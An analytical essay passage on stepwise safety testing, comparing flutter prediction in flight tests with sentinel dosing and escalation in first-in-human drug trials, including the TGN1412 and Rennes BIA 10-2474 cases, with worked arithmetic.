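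Von Schlippe compared flutter to the buckling of a column. An engineer can estimate a column's buckling load without breaking it by pressing slightly off-centre and plotting how far the column bends against the load. The bending grows slowly at first and then very quickly. The buckling load is the load at which the curve turns vertical. He plotted the size of a wing's vibration against speed in the same way.

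He tried this on a model wing 60 cm long in a wind tunnel. At each speed, an electric motor shook the wing through its range of frequencies. As speed rose, the largest response first shrank, because the moving air damped it, and then grew. He estimated a flutter speed of 24 metres per second from the steep part of the curve.

The test worked only when the motor shook the front of the wing. When he moved the shaking to the rear edge, the vibrations became jerky and he could no longer follow the approach to flutter. A force at the front made the wing bend and twist in the combination that draws energy from the airflow, while a force at the rear produced the opposite combination and damped the flutter he was trying to detect.

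Von Schlippe thought the method needed more theory and more wind tunnel tests before anyone tried it on an aircraft, but he wrote that circumstances, which he did not name, forced Junkers to go ahead. The company tested the rudders of a Ju 86 with and without their balance weights. When the weights were off, the response curve pointed to a flutter speed that matched one from an earlier flight, when the rudders had accidentally begun to vibrate. With the weights fitted, the response showed no continuous rise up to 400 km/h.

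German testers used the method successfully on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during flight tests. Kehoe says the crash was probably caused by inadequate excitation equipment and unsatisfactory measurement and recording. He doesn't say how far apart the test speeds were or blame their spacing, so the crash is weak evidence that the steps were too wide. It better supports the conclusion that steps of any size fail if the equipment doesn't excite and record the right vibration. Kehoe adds that German engineers came to blame badly placed exciters for poor responses that hid the onset of flutter. Von Schlippe had encountered the same problem in the wind tunnel.

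Weak excitation remained a problem long afterwards. In 1986, testers of the Transavia PL12, a light aircraft, relied on control movements and natural turbulence to shake it and found no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom vibrated violently. Engineers on the B-58 bomber found that they needed to excite the structure at least three to four times as strongly as natural turbulence did.

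Too little excitation can also cause false alarms. In tests of an F-16XL, damping estimates were consistently lower when turbulence shook the wing than when a vane shook it harder. A team using the turbulence estimates might have stopped early or taken smaller steps than necessary.

### Predictions that use more than damping

Damping often changes late, so engineers have looked for other quantities that show the approach of flutter sooner. In the classic form of wing flutter, a bending vibration and a twisting vibration draw closer in frequency and begin to feed each other. In 1964, Zimmerman and Weissenburger published a flutter margin that combines both frequencies and both rates of decay in one number. In Lind's version, with the terms grouped for readability, it is

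F = A² + 4β₁β₂B − C²,

where

A = (ω₂² − ω₁² + β₂² − β₁²)/2,

B = (ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + (β₂ + β₁)²/2,

C = (β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁) × (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂ + β₁)²/2.

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the frequencies of the two vibrations, in radians per second, and β₁ and β₂ are their growth rates, which are negative while the vibrations die away. F is positive when the wing is stable and reaches zero when either β does. The formula comes from a standard mathematical test of whether a system with two vibrations is stable.

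When both vibrations are lightly damped, the formula is close to

F ≈ (ω₂² − ω₁²)² × β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂)².

Suppose the two frequencies move from 8 and 12 cycles per second to 9 and 11, while both decay rates stay the same. In this version, F falls by three-quarters, although a plot of damping alone would be flat.

Engineers calculate F at several test points and fit it as a quadratic function of dynamic pressure rather than speed. They need at least three good measurements. They predict that flutter will begin at the pressure where the curve reaches zero.

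The flutterometer, which Lind developed with Marty Brenner at NASA, starts from a computer model. At each test point, it compares the model's predicted response with the response measured in flight. It then lets the model's properties vary over a range just wide enough to include the measurement. The worst-case flutter speed is the highest speed at which every version of the model in that range remains stable. A single good test point is enough to calculate this speed.

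### What happened on the test wing

NASA's test wing had a span of 18 inches and weighed 2.66 pounds, but its internal structure resembled that of a full-size wing. Because the team flew it until it fluttered, Lind could compare the predictions with the actual onset of flutter. Most earlier flight tests had stopped well short of flutter, so nobody knew how accurate their predictions had been.

The team flew 21 test points, at altitudes from 10,000 to 20,000 feet. Only 15 gave a usable damping value, because the instruments barely picked up the bending vibration at the other six. Lind first made a separate prediction at each Mach number from measurements at three altitudes. The table gives the results, in feet per second, for three of the five methods he compared. "None" means the fitted curve gave no physically possible flutter speed.

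| Mach number | Damping extrapolation | Flutter margin | Flutterometer | Reference flutter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | None | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | None | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | None | None | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | None | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | None | 843 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 852 | 871 |

The flutterometer produced a prediction every time, always 1% to 2% below the reference speed. Damping extrapolation was sometimes close and sometimes failed. The flutter margin produced no prediction until Mach 0.75, but at Mach 0.80 it was the most accurate of the three. Another method, not in the table, used turbulence data and predicted a flutter speed of 2,867 feet per second at Mach 0.65, almost four times the reference.

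The table probably makes the flutterometer look more accurate than it is. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, and Lind worked out the other reference speeds from the model and assumptions about how the wing would behave. The flutterometer also relies on a model of the wing, so its close agreement at lower Mach numbers is weak evidence of accuracy. At Mach 0.80, where the reference speed came from the flight itself, the flutterometer had the largest error of the three methods, although the error was on the safe side.

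Lind also combined the measurements from all Mach numbers to predict the flutter speed at 10,000 feet, where the true value was about 460 knots. The methods based only on flight data gave scattered predictions or none below 350 knots, but converged on the true speed above that. The flutterometer's estimate dropped slightly after the first test point, then stayed constant, below the true speed, for the rest of the test. It was conservative partly because this version never used the high-speed data to improve its underlying model.

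The damping showed no trend towards flutter until the wing was near 350 knots, about three-quarters of its flutter speed. A team relying on damping could have flown many closely spaced points below that speed without learning much about where flutter would begin. The two frequencies also gave little early warning, because they converged, if at all, only very close to flutter. That may help explain why the flutter margin didn't work any sooner.

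Lind therefore suggests using the flutterometer's estimate at low speeds and changing to the data-based methods as the aircraft approaches the estimated flutter speed, as does Tech Briefs. A team could take fairly wide steps at first and save closely spaced points for the range where they are informative. In accelerated titration in cancer trials, the steps narrow only after toxicity appears, whereas the flutterometer can show when to narrow them before damping begins to fall.

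The evidence comes from one small wing, whose calculated flutter speed was very sensitive to small changes in how its mass was distributed. The flutterometer also depends on the instruments detecting the vibration that will cause flutter. If they don't, the flutterometer uses the uncertainty the engineers assumed at the start or found at earlier test points.

### The margin beyond the last test point

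Regulators require aircraft to be free of flutter at speeds well above those they will reach in service. Manufacturers set a design dive speed, which is higher than the normal operating limit. For airliners, the FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) requires freedom from flutter up to 15% above the design dive speed. US rules for transport aircraft used a 20% margin in the 1940s, and the FAA still uses 20% for small aircraft.

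Test pilots do not normally fly through this margin. The US regulation for airliners, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires flutter tests up to the maximum dive speed demonstrated in flight. The tests must show adequate damping at every speed, with no "large and rapid reduction in damping" as the aircraft nears the maximum. Manufacturers usually cover the margin by calculation, using a model checked against ground and flight tests. If an airliner has a design dive speed of 400 knots, they must show that it would not flutter at 460 knots.

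The invented aircraft had a predicted flutter speed of 374 knots. A 15% margin limited its design dive speed to 325 knots, and a 20% margin limited it to 312. The team had already flown it safely at 360 knots, but the rules would not allow that speed in service.

The FAA is stricter with small aircraft when damping falls steeply as speed increases. Engineers normally assume that structural friction supplies about 3% damping beyond what they calculate, which can make up for a small predicted shortfall. When the drop is steep, the FAA suggests that the calculated damping should stay above zero up to 1.2 times the dive speed without counting this 3%, because an error of a few knots in the prediction could otherwise use up the whole allowance.

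### Flying past the flutter speed

In the late 2010s, NASA went beyond the usual limit by flying the X-56A faster than its open-loop flutter speed, the speed at which its wings would flutter without a control system to prevent it. The X-56A is an uncrewed research aircraft with long, flexible wings that would otherwise flutter within its normal range of speeds. Sensors detected the vibration, and a computer moved the control surfaces to suppress it.

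On an ordinary aircraft, the damping that engineers measure comes from the structure and the airflow around it. On the X-56A, the measured damping also included the effect of the control system, so healthy damping didn't mean that the wings would be stable without that system. Engineers had to estimate the open-loop flutter speed, at which flutter would begin without the control system, from the aircraft's behaviour while the system was suppressing flutter.

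They also had to know how much error the control system could tolerate. If the computer responds too strongly or too late, its corrections can strengthen the vibration. For airliners, the FAA requires adequate margins against both kinds of error. Above the open-loop flutter speed, a control system failure could also start flutter immediately, even at a speed the aircraft had already flown safely. The aircraft would then have to slow down before the vibration broke its wings.

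## Dosing one person first, then the others

A flight test puts one aircraft at risk at each new speed, but a drug trial may give each new dose to six or more people, so its planners also have to decide how long to wait between participants. In a trial on 13 March 2006, staff at a London research unit waited ten minutes between participants.

They were giving eight healthy men the first infusions of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. In rodents, the antibody had acted mainly on a subset of T cells that restrains the immune system, and its developer, TeGenero, expected the same in people. Instead, it activated all kinds of T cells, which released large amounts of cytokines, the immune system's signaling proteins. The men developed violent inflammation known as a cytokine storm.

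The timetable below comes from the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The society set up the working party, made up mainly of statisticians, because of this trial.

| Infusion began | Substance | Time from infusion to critical care |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | TGN1412 | 16 hours |
| 8:10 | Placebo | |
| 8:20 | TGN1412 | 15.5 hours |
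| 8:30 | TGN1412 | 16 hours |
| 8:40 | TGN1412 | 12 hours |
| 8:50 | TGN1412 | 16 hours |
| 9:00 | TGN1412 | 16 hours |
| 9:10 | Placebo | |

The working party, citing the clinical report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, puts the first symptoms one to two hours after dosing. The first man would therefore have fallen ill between 9:00 and 10:00, and the staff were already starting the last infusion of the drug at 9:00. *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025) cites the same report but says the symptoms began almost immediately. The later onset fits better with the staff continuing to the end of the list. Five of the six men spent about a month in intensive care, and the sixth spent more than three months there.

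The protocol required 14 days of observation between cohorts, but the ten-minute gap within a cohort seems to have had no safety purpose. The volunteers' information sheet said, "For practical reasons, the time of dosing will be staggered." TeGenero had considered a cytokine reaction possible but unlikely, and planned to check for one with blood samples taken one and four hours after each infusion. The first man's first sample was therefore due at 9:00 and had to go to an outside laboratory. In monkeys, two inflammatory cytokines had peaked about two hours after the dose. Neither the UK regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the ten-minute gap.

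### How many people receive the drug before the first warning

Suppose the staff dose one person every d minutes, each person has the same probability p of reacting, and every reaction becomes visible L minutes after the dose. On average, the first person who will react is number 1/p in the queue, which is the tenth person if p is 0.1. While that person's reaction is developing, the staff dose another L/d people. The expected number dosed by the first visible reaction is therefore about

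N = 1/p + L/d.

The first person to react counts as one reaction, and a fraction p of the people dosed during the wait will react too. The expected number of reactions is therefore 1 + p × L/d, where L is the latency, d is the gap between people, and L/d is rounded down to a whole number. The second term is zero when the gap is longer than the latency.

Every man who received TGN1412 reacted, so p was close to 1. With a ten-minute gap and a latency of 60 minutes, N = 1 + 60/10 = 7. The seventh man's infusion began at 9:00, 60 minutes after the first, and only one of those seven men had received the placebo. With a latency of 120 minutes, N would be 13, which is larger than the cohort.

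With three hours between doses, only the first man would have received the drug. But if nothing had gone wrong, dosing all eight men would have taken 21 hours instead of 70 minutes.

In practice, L has to include the time taken to detect the effect as well as the latency. If the staff had dismissed a headache and fever as minor and kept dosing until the first man went into critical care, 16 hours after his infusion, they would have treated six men with a three-hour gap between men, but only one with a 24-hour gap.

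For a reaction that affects one person in ten, with the same ten-minute gap and one-hour latency, the formula gives N = 10 + 6 = 16 and an expected 1.6 reactions. A gap longer than an hour reduces these figures to 10 people and one reaction. Longer gaps therefore help most with reactions that nearly everyone has.

Most cohorts have fewer than 16 people, so the staff may finish one without seeing such a reaction. The next table compares three ways of dosing six people, assuming that the staff stop at the first reaction they see and that every wait is longer than the latency.

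| Chance that each person reacts | Chance that one sentinel reacts | Expected reactions, all six at once | One sentinel, then five together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Dosing one sentinel first would have spared five of the six men in London. But if a reaction affects only one person in ten, a single sentinel has a 10% chance of revealing it, and the expected number of reactions barely falls. Even dosing all six people has only a 47% chance of revealing it, and a trial would need 22 sentinels for a 90% chance.

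### The working party's "proper interval"

The Royal Statistical Society working party recommended a "proper interval" between successive subjects in first-in-human trials, unless the company could show that the risk was low enough for simultaneous dosing. The interval should give problems time to emerge before the next person receives the drug, and its length should depend on how the drug is expected to move through and affect the body. The company should justify the interval in the protocol and state how long safety-related laboratory results will take to arrive. In London, the cytokine results may not have reached the unit on the day of the infusions.

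A joint report by two British industry associations recommended waiting at least until the drug reached its expected peak level in the blood or its greatest effect before dosing the next person. The working party suggested that, at the beginning of a trial, it might be safer to wait until the level had fallen from its peak with no adverse reaction. For antibodies that stay in the blood for weeks, this stricter rule could require a longer gap between two people than the TGN1412 protocol required between two cohorts.

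A sentinel is useful because one person's reaction can reveal something about the drug that applies to everyone else. The working party gives an example, in a discussion of how to assess risk, that makes this precise. A researcher called Smith is 99% sure that a drug harms one person in 1,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it harms eight in ten. The first volunteer's risk is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009.

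Another researcher, Jones, is certain that the drug harms 0.9% of people. Smith and Jones agree about the first volunteer's risk. If that volunteer fell ill, Jones would still put the next person's risk at 0.9%. Smith, by Bayes' theorem, would be 89% sure that the drug was the dangerous kind and would put the next person's risk at 71%.

If the example is extended to a cohort of six who all receive the drug together, both researchers expect 0.054 injuries. If staff dose one person first and stop after a reaction, Jones's figure hardly changes, but Smith's falls to 0.022. Dosing the six one at a time lowers it further to 0.016. Most of the benefit comes from the first wait, and the benefit depends on the small chance that the drug is very dangerous. A new kind of drug with no good animal model resembles Smith's case.

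The working party saw "no compelling reason, apart from speed, cost, convenience" and more consistent measurements of drug levels, to treat subjects simultaneously. It considered two ways to give six people the drug and six others a placebo. Dosing all 12 one at a time in random order requires 11 intervals, because the next person might always be on the drug, while dosing six pairs, each with one person on the drug and one on the placebo, requires only five. With 24-hour intervals, the first method takes 11 days and the second takes five. Pairing makes it easier to guess who received what, because there are only 64 possible arrangements instead of 924. The working party thought this mattered more for judging mild complaints such as headaches, which people on placebo also have, than for detecting severe reactions.

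The UK government had meanwhile appointed an expert group under Professor Gordon Duff, who chaired the country's Commission on Human Medicines. Its final report, published in December 2006, made 22 recommendations. According to Bonate and colleagues, the recommendations included leaving an appropriate period between dosing individual volunteers and starting at a dose no higher than the lowest one likely to have a measurable effect in people. A low starting dose protects the first volunteer, who doesn't benefit from a longer interval.

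### The European rules of 2007 and 2017

The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on the subject in 2007. Bird, Bailey and colleagues quote both the consultation draft and the final text in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*. In the draft, the agency wanted trials of high-risk drugs to dose people in sequence within each cohort and to justify any exception. In the final version, the agency considered it "usually" appropriate to give the first dose to one person alone. The rest of each cohort should then be dosed in sequence, with any exception justified.

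Bird and colleagues, all former members of the 2007 working party, believe that the consultation weakened these provisions. The passages they quote give only limited support for this. The word "usually" left more room for exceptions, but the final text also added dosing one person separately first and kept sequential dosing for the others.

The European Medicines Agency revised the guideline in 2017. Section 8.2.6 extends the use of a sentinel, or a sentinel pair if the trial uses a placebo, to the first dose in any cohort, in both the single-dose and multiple-dose parts of a trial. Before anyone else in the cohort receives the drug, the investigators must review all the sentinels' data, and stopping rules must be in place.

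A company may omit the sentinel if it gives a clear scientific reason in proportion to the risk. The corresponding passage of the 2016 draft, quoted by Bird and colleagues, does not include this exception. The 2017 section also lacks the earlier guideline's general call for sequential dosing after the first person. The current rule therefore covers more cohorts than the old one but involves less sequential dosing within each. In the table above, dosing the other five together rather than one at a time raises the expected number of reactions from 0.98 to 1.75 if the reaction affects half of people, but makes no difference if it affects everyone.

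The agency suggests continuing or starting the sentinel approach at later stages where the risk may rise. Examples are doses at which effects increase steeply, doses that nearly saturate the drug's target, and exposures close to the trial's maximum. It also suggests the approach when there are worrying signs too mild to trigger a stopping rule.

The guideline gives no number of hours for the wait. It should depend on how the drug behaves in the body and how uncertain the investigators are about it, so the company has to make the case for each drug. Published trials show how widely the answers vary:

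- In a trial of BV100, an infused antibiotic, the investigators reviewed up to 48 hours of safety data from a sentinel pair before dosing the others, according to *Single-ascending and multiple-ascending dose study of the pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability*.
- The *TRUE-1* plan for a snakebite drug sets a wait of 24 hours after the sentinel in one cohort and 72 hours in the next two. In every cohort, the staff also leave at least 30 minutes between people.
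- *Photochemical Internalization Enhanced Vaccination Is Safe, and Gives Promising Cellular Immune Responses* reports a trial with two sentinels in turn. The investigator reviewed at least 40 hours of data after each before treating the other four people.
- In a trial of an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, three sentinels at each dose level received it at least 24 hours apart. The investigators then reviewed the first seven days after vaccination before enrolling the other 12 people, as *A novel and safe SmartCap® SC101 to develop the COVID-19 mRNA vaccine* describes.

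The last design has a 27% chance of revealing a reaction that affects one person in ten, compared with 10% for a single sentinel. It also allows time for reactions that take several days to appear.

Repeated doses complicate the choice, because a sentinel may tolerate the first dose and react to the fifth. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* records a discussion at a forum of EUFEMED, a European association for early-stage drug research. Delegates reported different practices and didn't know whether every step in a multiple-dose trial needed its own sentinels, or whether the wait should depend on the drug or on what the clinic could manage. *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch* describes a trial of this antifungal drug in which the first two people in a cohort completed all seven days of dosing before the others began. *Clinical translation of anti-inflammatory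 effects of Prevotella histicola* describes a trial of a microbial treatment for inflammation in which the investigators reviewed only the first three days of repeated dosing. They used no sentinels in a later cohort, because an earlier one had already received the same dose.

### More sentinels or fewer

Bird and colleagues think one sentinel pair is generally not enough if people differ widely in their susceptibility to harm. They say that some or all cohorts may need several pairs, dosed at least 24 hours apart, and they want regulators to assess the safeguards for each cohort separately. Each pair includes only one person on the drug, so if a third of people are susceptible, one pair has a 33% chance of revealing the danger and three pairs have a 70% chance.

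Bonate and colleagues, writing for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, use the same arithmetic to argue that sentinels should be used less routinely, because a sentinel will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in ten. They also worry that an uneventful first day creates a false sense of security. They would rather rely on careful dose selection, close monitoring and a better understanding of the drug before the trial. In their view, developers and regulators should decide drug by drug whether a sentinel is needed.

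They would recommend sentinels for drugs with a new mechanism, a steep rise in effect with dose, or no reliable animal model. They would also recommend them for drugs that bind permanently to their target and drugs whose toxic effects in animals would be impossible to monitor in people. They doubt that a trial needs sentinels when it tests, for example, a compound that the body converts into an already approved drug. TGN1412 would have met their criteria, and they accept that a sentinel would have spared the other men.

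The 2017 European guideline allows a company to omit sentinels if it has a scientific reason, so Bonate and colleagues are mistaken in complaining that it never does. German specialists also read the guideline as permitting exceptions. *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications*, their consensus paper, treats a sentinel in any cohort as generally appropriate and asks for a risk-based justification for leaving one out. The remaining disagreement is over whether a company should have to justify omitting a sentinel, as in Europe, or using one, as Bonate and colleagues suggest. They also object to ethics committees in the United States that demand sentinels when the Food and Drug Administration has not asked for them. The agency has issued no guidance on the subject, although Bonate and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that it often requires or recommends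 sentinels.

Neither Bonate and colleagues nor Bird and colleagues count how often a sentinel has caught a reaction. Bonate and colleagues cite figures from a Pfizer research unit, where 34 of 11,028 healthy participants who received a study drug had serious adverse events. Eleven of these events were related to the drug, about one per 1,000 participants. If the unit had treated everyone in groups of six and begun each group with one sentinel, about two of the 11 events would have happened to sentinels. Stopping after those two events would have prevented injuries only if others in the same groups would also have reacted.

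This suggests that sentinels rarely prevent anything in an ordinary trial, but an average rate is a poor guide to a drug unlike those it was calculated from. In the days after the London trial, commentators reassured the public by citing the good safety record of first-in-human studies. The Royal Statistical Society working party noted that this record came mainly from chemical drugs and that there was little evidence about new antibodies in healthy volunteers. The same objection applies to the Pfizer figures, since the strongest reason for a sentinel is the rare drug that harms almost everyone who receives it.

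That reason supports using one sentinel for any drug with substantial unknowns, but it doesn't justify several, because dosing the first person would already reveal the danger. The case for several is strongest for reactions that affect perhaps a third or a half of people. For a reaction that affects one in ten, even dosing all six people separately only reduces the expected number of reactions from 0.60 to 0.47, and it requires five waits.

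### A decision tree for sentinels

*Sentinel dosing* (Heuberger, Jongh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decision tree for choosing which cohorts in an early trial should start with a sentinel, to make these case-by-case decisions more consistent. The choice depends on the design of the trial, the drug itself, and what earlier laboratory, animal or human studies have shown about it. Senior scientists from the largest contract research organisations in the Netherlands, which run trials for drug companies, developed the tree. They consulted members of the ethics committee that reviews most of the country's early drug trials.

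Three Dutch trial units have used the tree since 2024 for trials they submit to that committee. Investigators and reviewers can therefore work from the same questions, which may reduce the inconsistent demands that Bonate and colleagues describe. However, the tree rests on expert judgement, and its use by three units doesn't show that it picks the right cohorts.

Hinder and Sinha (2025), in *Letter to the editor of the Brit J Clin Pharmacol*, welcome the proposal, particularly because it also covers later trials that move to untested exposures or longer treatment. One of the two additions they ask for is whether a drug with a new mechanism blocks or activates its target. A blocking drug can at most shut its target down, so its maximum effect is easier to predict. TGN1412 activated its target, and the response went far beyond what its developers had intended.

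They also consider metabolites, the substances the body makes as it breaks down a drug. Some may form only in humans and build up only with repeated doses, so animal tests and a single-dose sentinel would both miss them. Researchers have discussed this possibility for the drug tested at Rennes. The only sentinel pair in that trial was in the lowest single-dose cohort, and the first volunteer to fall seriously ill did so on the fifth day of repeated dosing.

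## The Rennes trial of 2016

BIA 10-2474, the drug tested at Rennes, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is a signalling molecule that acts on some of the same brain receptors as cannabis. The Portuguese company BIAL hoped that raising anandamide would relieve nerve pain. About ten similar drugs already existed. Several had disappointed as treatments, but none had caused brain damage. BIAL hired Biotrial, a French research company, to run the first trial in people.

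The dates below come from *Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016) by ANSM, the French medicines agency. Each cohort had eight healthy volunteers, six on the drug and two on placebo.

| Dose (mg) | Single dose | One dose a day for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9–10 July 2015 | |
| 1.25 | 11 August | |
| 2.5 | 19 August | 6–15 October |
| 5 | 26 August | 28 October–6 November |
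| 10 | 3 September | 17–26 November |
| 20 | 16 September | 9–18 December |
| 40 | 30 September | |
| 50 | | From 6 January 2016 |
| 100 | 9 October | |

Another 12 people took 40 mg twice, once fasting and once after breakfast. Biotrial reported no serious adverse event at any of these doses before January 2016.

On Sunday 10 January, the day of the fifth 50 mg dose, one man developed blurred vision, a severe headache, slurred speech and unsteady movements. He was in hospital by evening. At about eight the next morning, before the results of his brain scan were in, Biotrial gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. The sick man fell into a coma that day, and Biotrial and BIAL stopped the trial. He died on 17 January.

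Four more of the six people on the drug developed neurological symptoms. According to Bird and colleagues, two of them went to hospital on 11 January and two on 12 January, and the sixth person went on 13 January as a precaution. The ANSM chronology instead puts all five admissions between 13 and 15 January. The two volunteers on placebo stayed well.

ANSM appointed a committee of outside experts to look for the cause. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) records headaches in all five patients, a loss of coordination in three, reduced consciousness in three and memory problems in two. Scans of four patients showed similar damage on both sides of the brain, in the hippocampus and the brainstem. Two survivors still had trouble with coordination and memory when they left hospital.

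### A reaction on the fifth day

Biotrial used no sentinels in the repeated-dose part. The protocol allowed staff to dose up to four people one day before the others if earlier results had raised a safety concern. Staff had no such concern before the 50 mg cohort, so all eight people started together.

BIAL's scientists defended this in *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (Rocha, Santos and colleagues, 2022). BIAL funded the study and employed several of its authors, and French legal proceedings were still pending. The scientists point out that the first symptoms appeared five to seven days after the first dose, so a 24-hour stagger would not have kept the other volunteers from taking the drug. They are right that the sentinel would have looked well on the second day.

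A one-day stagger might still have reduced the harm. If a sentinel had started on 6 January and the others on 7 January, the others would have taken four doses, a total of 200 mg, by the evening of 10 January. The 20 mg cohort had taken the same total over ten days without serious harm. But the sentinel would have had to be one of the people who fell ill early. Bird and colleagues report symptoms in only two volunteers by the fifth day, so a sentinel picked at random from the six would have had a one in three chance of being one of them. Biotrial would also have had to stop dosing that evening, but in the actual trial it gave the next dose.

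A sentinel who finished the ten-day course before anyone else started would have given a much better warning. Five of the six people on the drug fell ill, so a sentinel chosen from the six would have had an 83% chance of being one of those five. If staff had stopped after the sentinel reacted, the expected number of people harmed would have been about 1.7 instead of five. The wait would have added at least ten days to each of the five cohorts, or at least 50 days in total. The ANSM committee recommended extending staggered dosing to repeated-dose cohorts but did not specify the interval.

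Biotrial could have withheld the sixth dose even without a sentinel. The committee inferred from the timing that the company had not at first thought a link with the drug possible. According to press reports cited by Bird and colleagues, however, the duty doctor who sent the man to hospital had asked whether his condition might be related to the drug. It is unknown whether skipping that dose would have spared any of the other five volunteers, since each had already taken 250 mg by then and one already had symptoms.

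### The step from 20 to 50 mg

The daily dose doubled three times, from 2.5 to 20 mg, and then increased 2.5-fold, to 50 mg. The ANSM committee called this last step too abrupt and said that common sense favoured smaller steps at the end. It concluded that the acceleration had probably contributed significantly to the accident.

The protocol, BIAL's *A double-blind, randomised, placebo-controlled, combined single and multiple ascending dose study* (2015), listed the single doses but did not specify the repeated doses or the steps between them, which the team was to choose from earlier results. It provided for four repeated-dose cohorts, and up to four more if the trial had not reached the maximum tolerated dose. The 50 mg cohort was the first of the extra cohorts. Bird and colleagues, who consider it ill-advised to search for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers, found no written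 reason for choosing 50 mg. The only explanation they found was second-hand. The man who died had told his partner that the team chose 50 mg over 40 mg because it expected 40 mg to have too little effect.

They also criticise the decision to approve the single and repeated doses together. If BIAL had needed separate approval for the repeated doses, it would have had to show ANSM and the ethics committee the single-dose results first. Under the combined approval, Biotrial's investigator and BIAL's medical monitor decided each step.

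Under the modified Fibonacci scheme, the daily doses would have been 2.5, 5, 8.3, 12.5, 17.5, 23, 31, 41 and 55 mg. The trial would have reached 50 mg at about the ninth level instead of the fifth. The repeated-dose cohorts at Rennes started 23 days apart on average, so four more levels would have taken about three months and put 24 more people on the drug.

Whether those levels would have given a warning depends on how the drug did its damage. The committee thought the harm depended on the cumulative dose. The people who fell ill had taken 250 to 300 mg in total, more than anyone in the earlier cohorts. The timing below assumes that 250 mg was enough to cause harm, however quickly people took it.

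| Daily dose | How the trial could have reached it | Total after ten days | Day the total reaches 250 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | Fourth level at Rennes | 200 mg | Never |
| 23 mg | Sixth Fibonacci level | 233 mg | Never |
| 31 mg | Seventh Fibonacci level | 311 mg | Day 9 |
| 40 mg | One more doubling | 400 mg | Day 7 |
| 50 mg | Fifth level at Rennes | 500 mg | Day 5 |

On this assumption, another doubling would have delayed the harm by only two days. The Fibonacci steps would have moved it to the 31 mg cohort, near the end of the course. They would have helped mainly after the first symptom, when each extra day of dosing would have added 31 mg instead of 50 mg. If the harm depended more on the daily dose than on the total, a cohort at 31 or 41 mg might have had milder symptoms. The committee thought the toxicity had appeared at a threshold, "as if something gave way or swung suddenly",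 so that cohort might also have had no symptoms.

Rocha and colleagues reply that the last single-dose step, from 40 to 100 mg, had the same ratio of 2.5, caused no harm and produced higher blood levels than the 50 mg cohort reached. The cohort's peak levels were therefore within the range already tested, but the earlier step tested only one dose per person. They acknowledge that, from the fifth dose, the 50 mg cohort had taken more of the drug than any earlier volunteer.

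The trial had little to gain from the step, which strengthens the case against it. Animal data had predicted that blocking FAAH completely would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg was enough in the volunteers. According to the paper, on the tenth day people taking 2.5 mg had about nine times as much anandamide in their blood as people on placebo, and people taking 20 mg had about 11 times as much. An eightfold increase in dose had raised anandamide by only 16%.

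The committee called the planned maximum of 100 mg "absolutely excessive", because it was 20 times the dose that blocked the enzyme FAAH. Rocha and colleagues answer that Pfizer had tested a similar drug at 133 times its fully blocking dose without harm. But according to the committee, Pfizer's drug began to affect other enzymes only at about 14,000 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, and BIA 10-2474 at 50 to 100 times. A large excess of Pfizer's drug was therefore much less likely to reach another target.

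### Blood results from two cohorts earlier

When the team chose 50 mg, its latest blood-level results from repeated dosing came from the 10 mg cohort. The 20 mg cohort had finished 19 days before the 50 mg cohort started, but its laboratory results were not ready. For most of the single doses, the protocol also had the team review each cohort's blood results one dose level late. The ANSM committee wanted future trials to wait for the results from each dose level before starting the next.

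The committee thought the missing results mattered because exposure to the drug had begun to rise more than in proportion to the dose. It also found that the half-life, the time the blood level takes to fall by half, grew longer at high doses. The most likely reason was that the body's means of clearing the drug became saturated somewhere between 40 and 100 mg. In some people taking 50 mg a day, the level before each dose was still rising on the fifth and sixth days.

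The committee published few of the measurements behind this. Five years later, Rocha and colleagues published average values for every cohort and concluded that exposure was proportional to dose throughout and that the half-life was 8 to 10 hours on the tenth day. The next table is calculated from their single-dose averages. If exposure were exactly proportional, the middle column would be constant.

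| Single dose (mg) | Exposure per mg (ng·h/mL) | Half-life (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 114 | 6.5 |
| 2.5 | 135 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 150 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 161 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 208 | 8.7 |
| 40 | 221 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 232 | 9.1 |

Exposure per milligram doubled over the whole range, so the claim of proportionality is too strong. (The paper's statistical test for single doses doesn't support the claim, because the summary figures are identical to those for the first day of repeated dosing and seem to have been copied.) But most of the increase came below 20 mg. Between 40 and 100 mg, where the committee suspected saturation, exposure per milligram rose by only 5%. On the first day of repeated dosing, it was also nearly constant from 2.5 to 50 mg.

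The paper's data give some support to the committee's view of the half-life. With a half-life of 10 hours, the blood level should settle within about two days, but Rocha and colleagues report that it took five or six. At 20 mg a day, exposure was 1.57 times as high on the tenth day as on the first. A 10-hour half-life predicts a factor of 1.23, while 1.57 corresponds to a half-life of about 16 hours.

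To see whether this difference could explain the accident, suppose that someone takes a dose D every 24 hours and that the drug has a half-life of h hours. Once the level has settled, the amount in the body just after each dose is

A = D / (1 − 2^(−24/h)).

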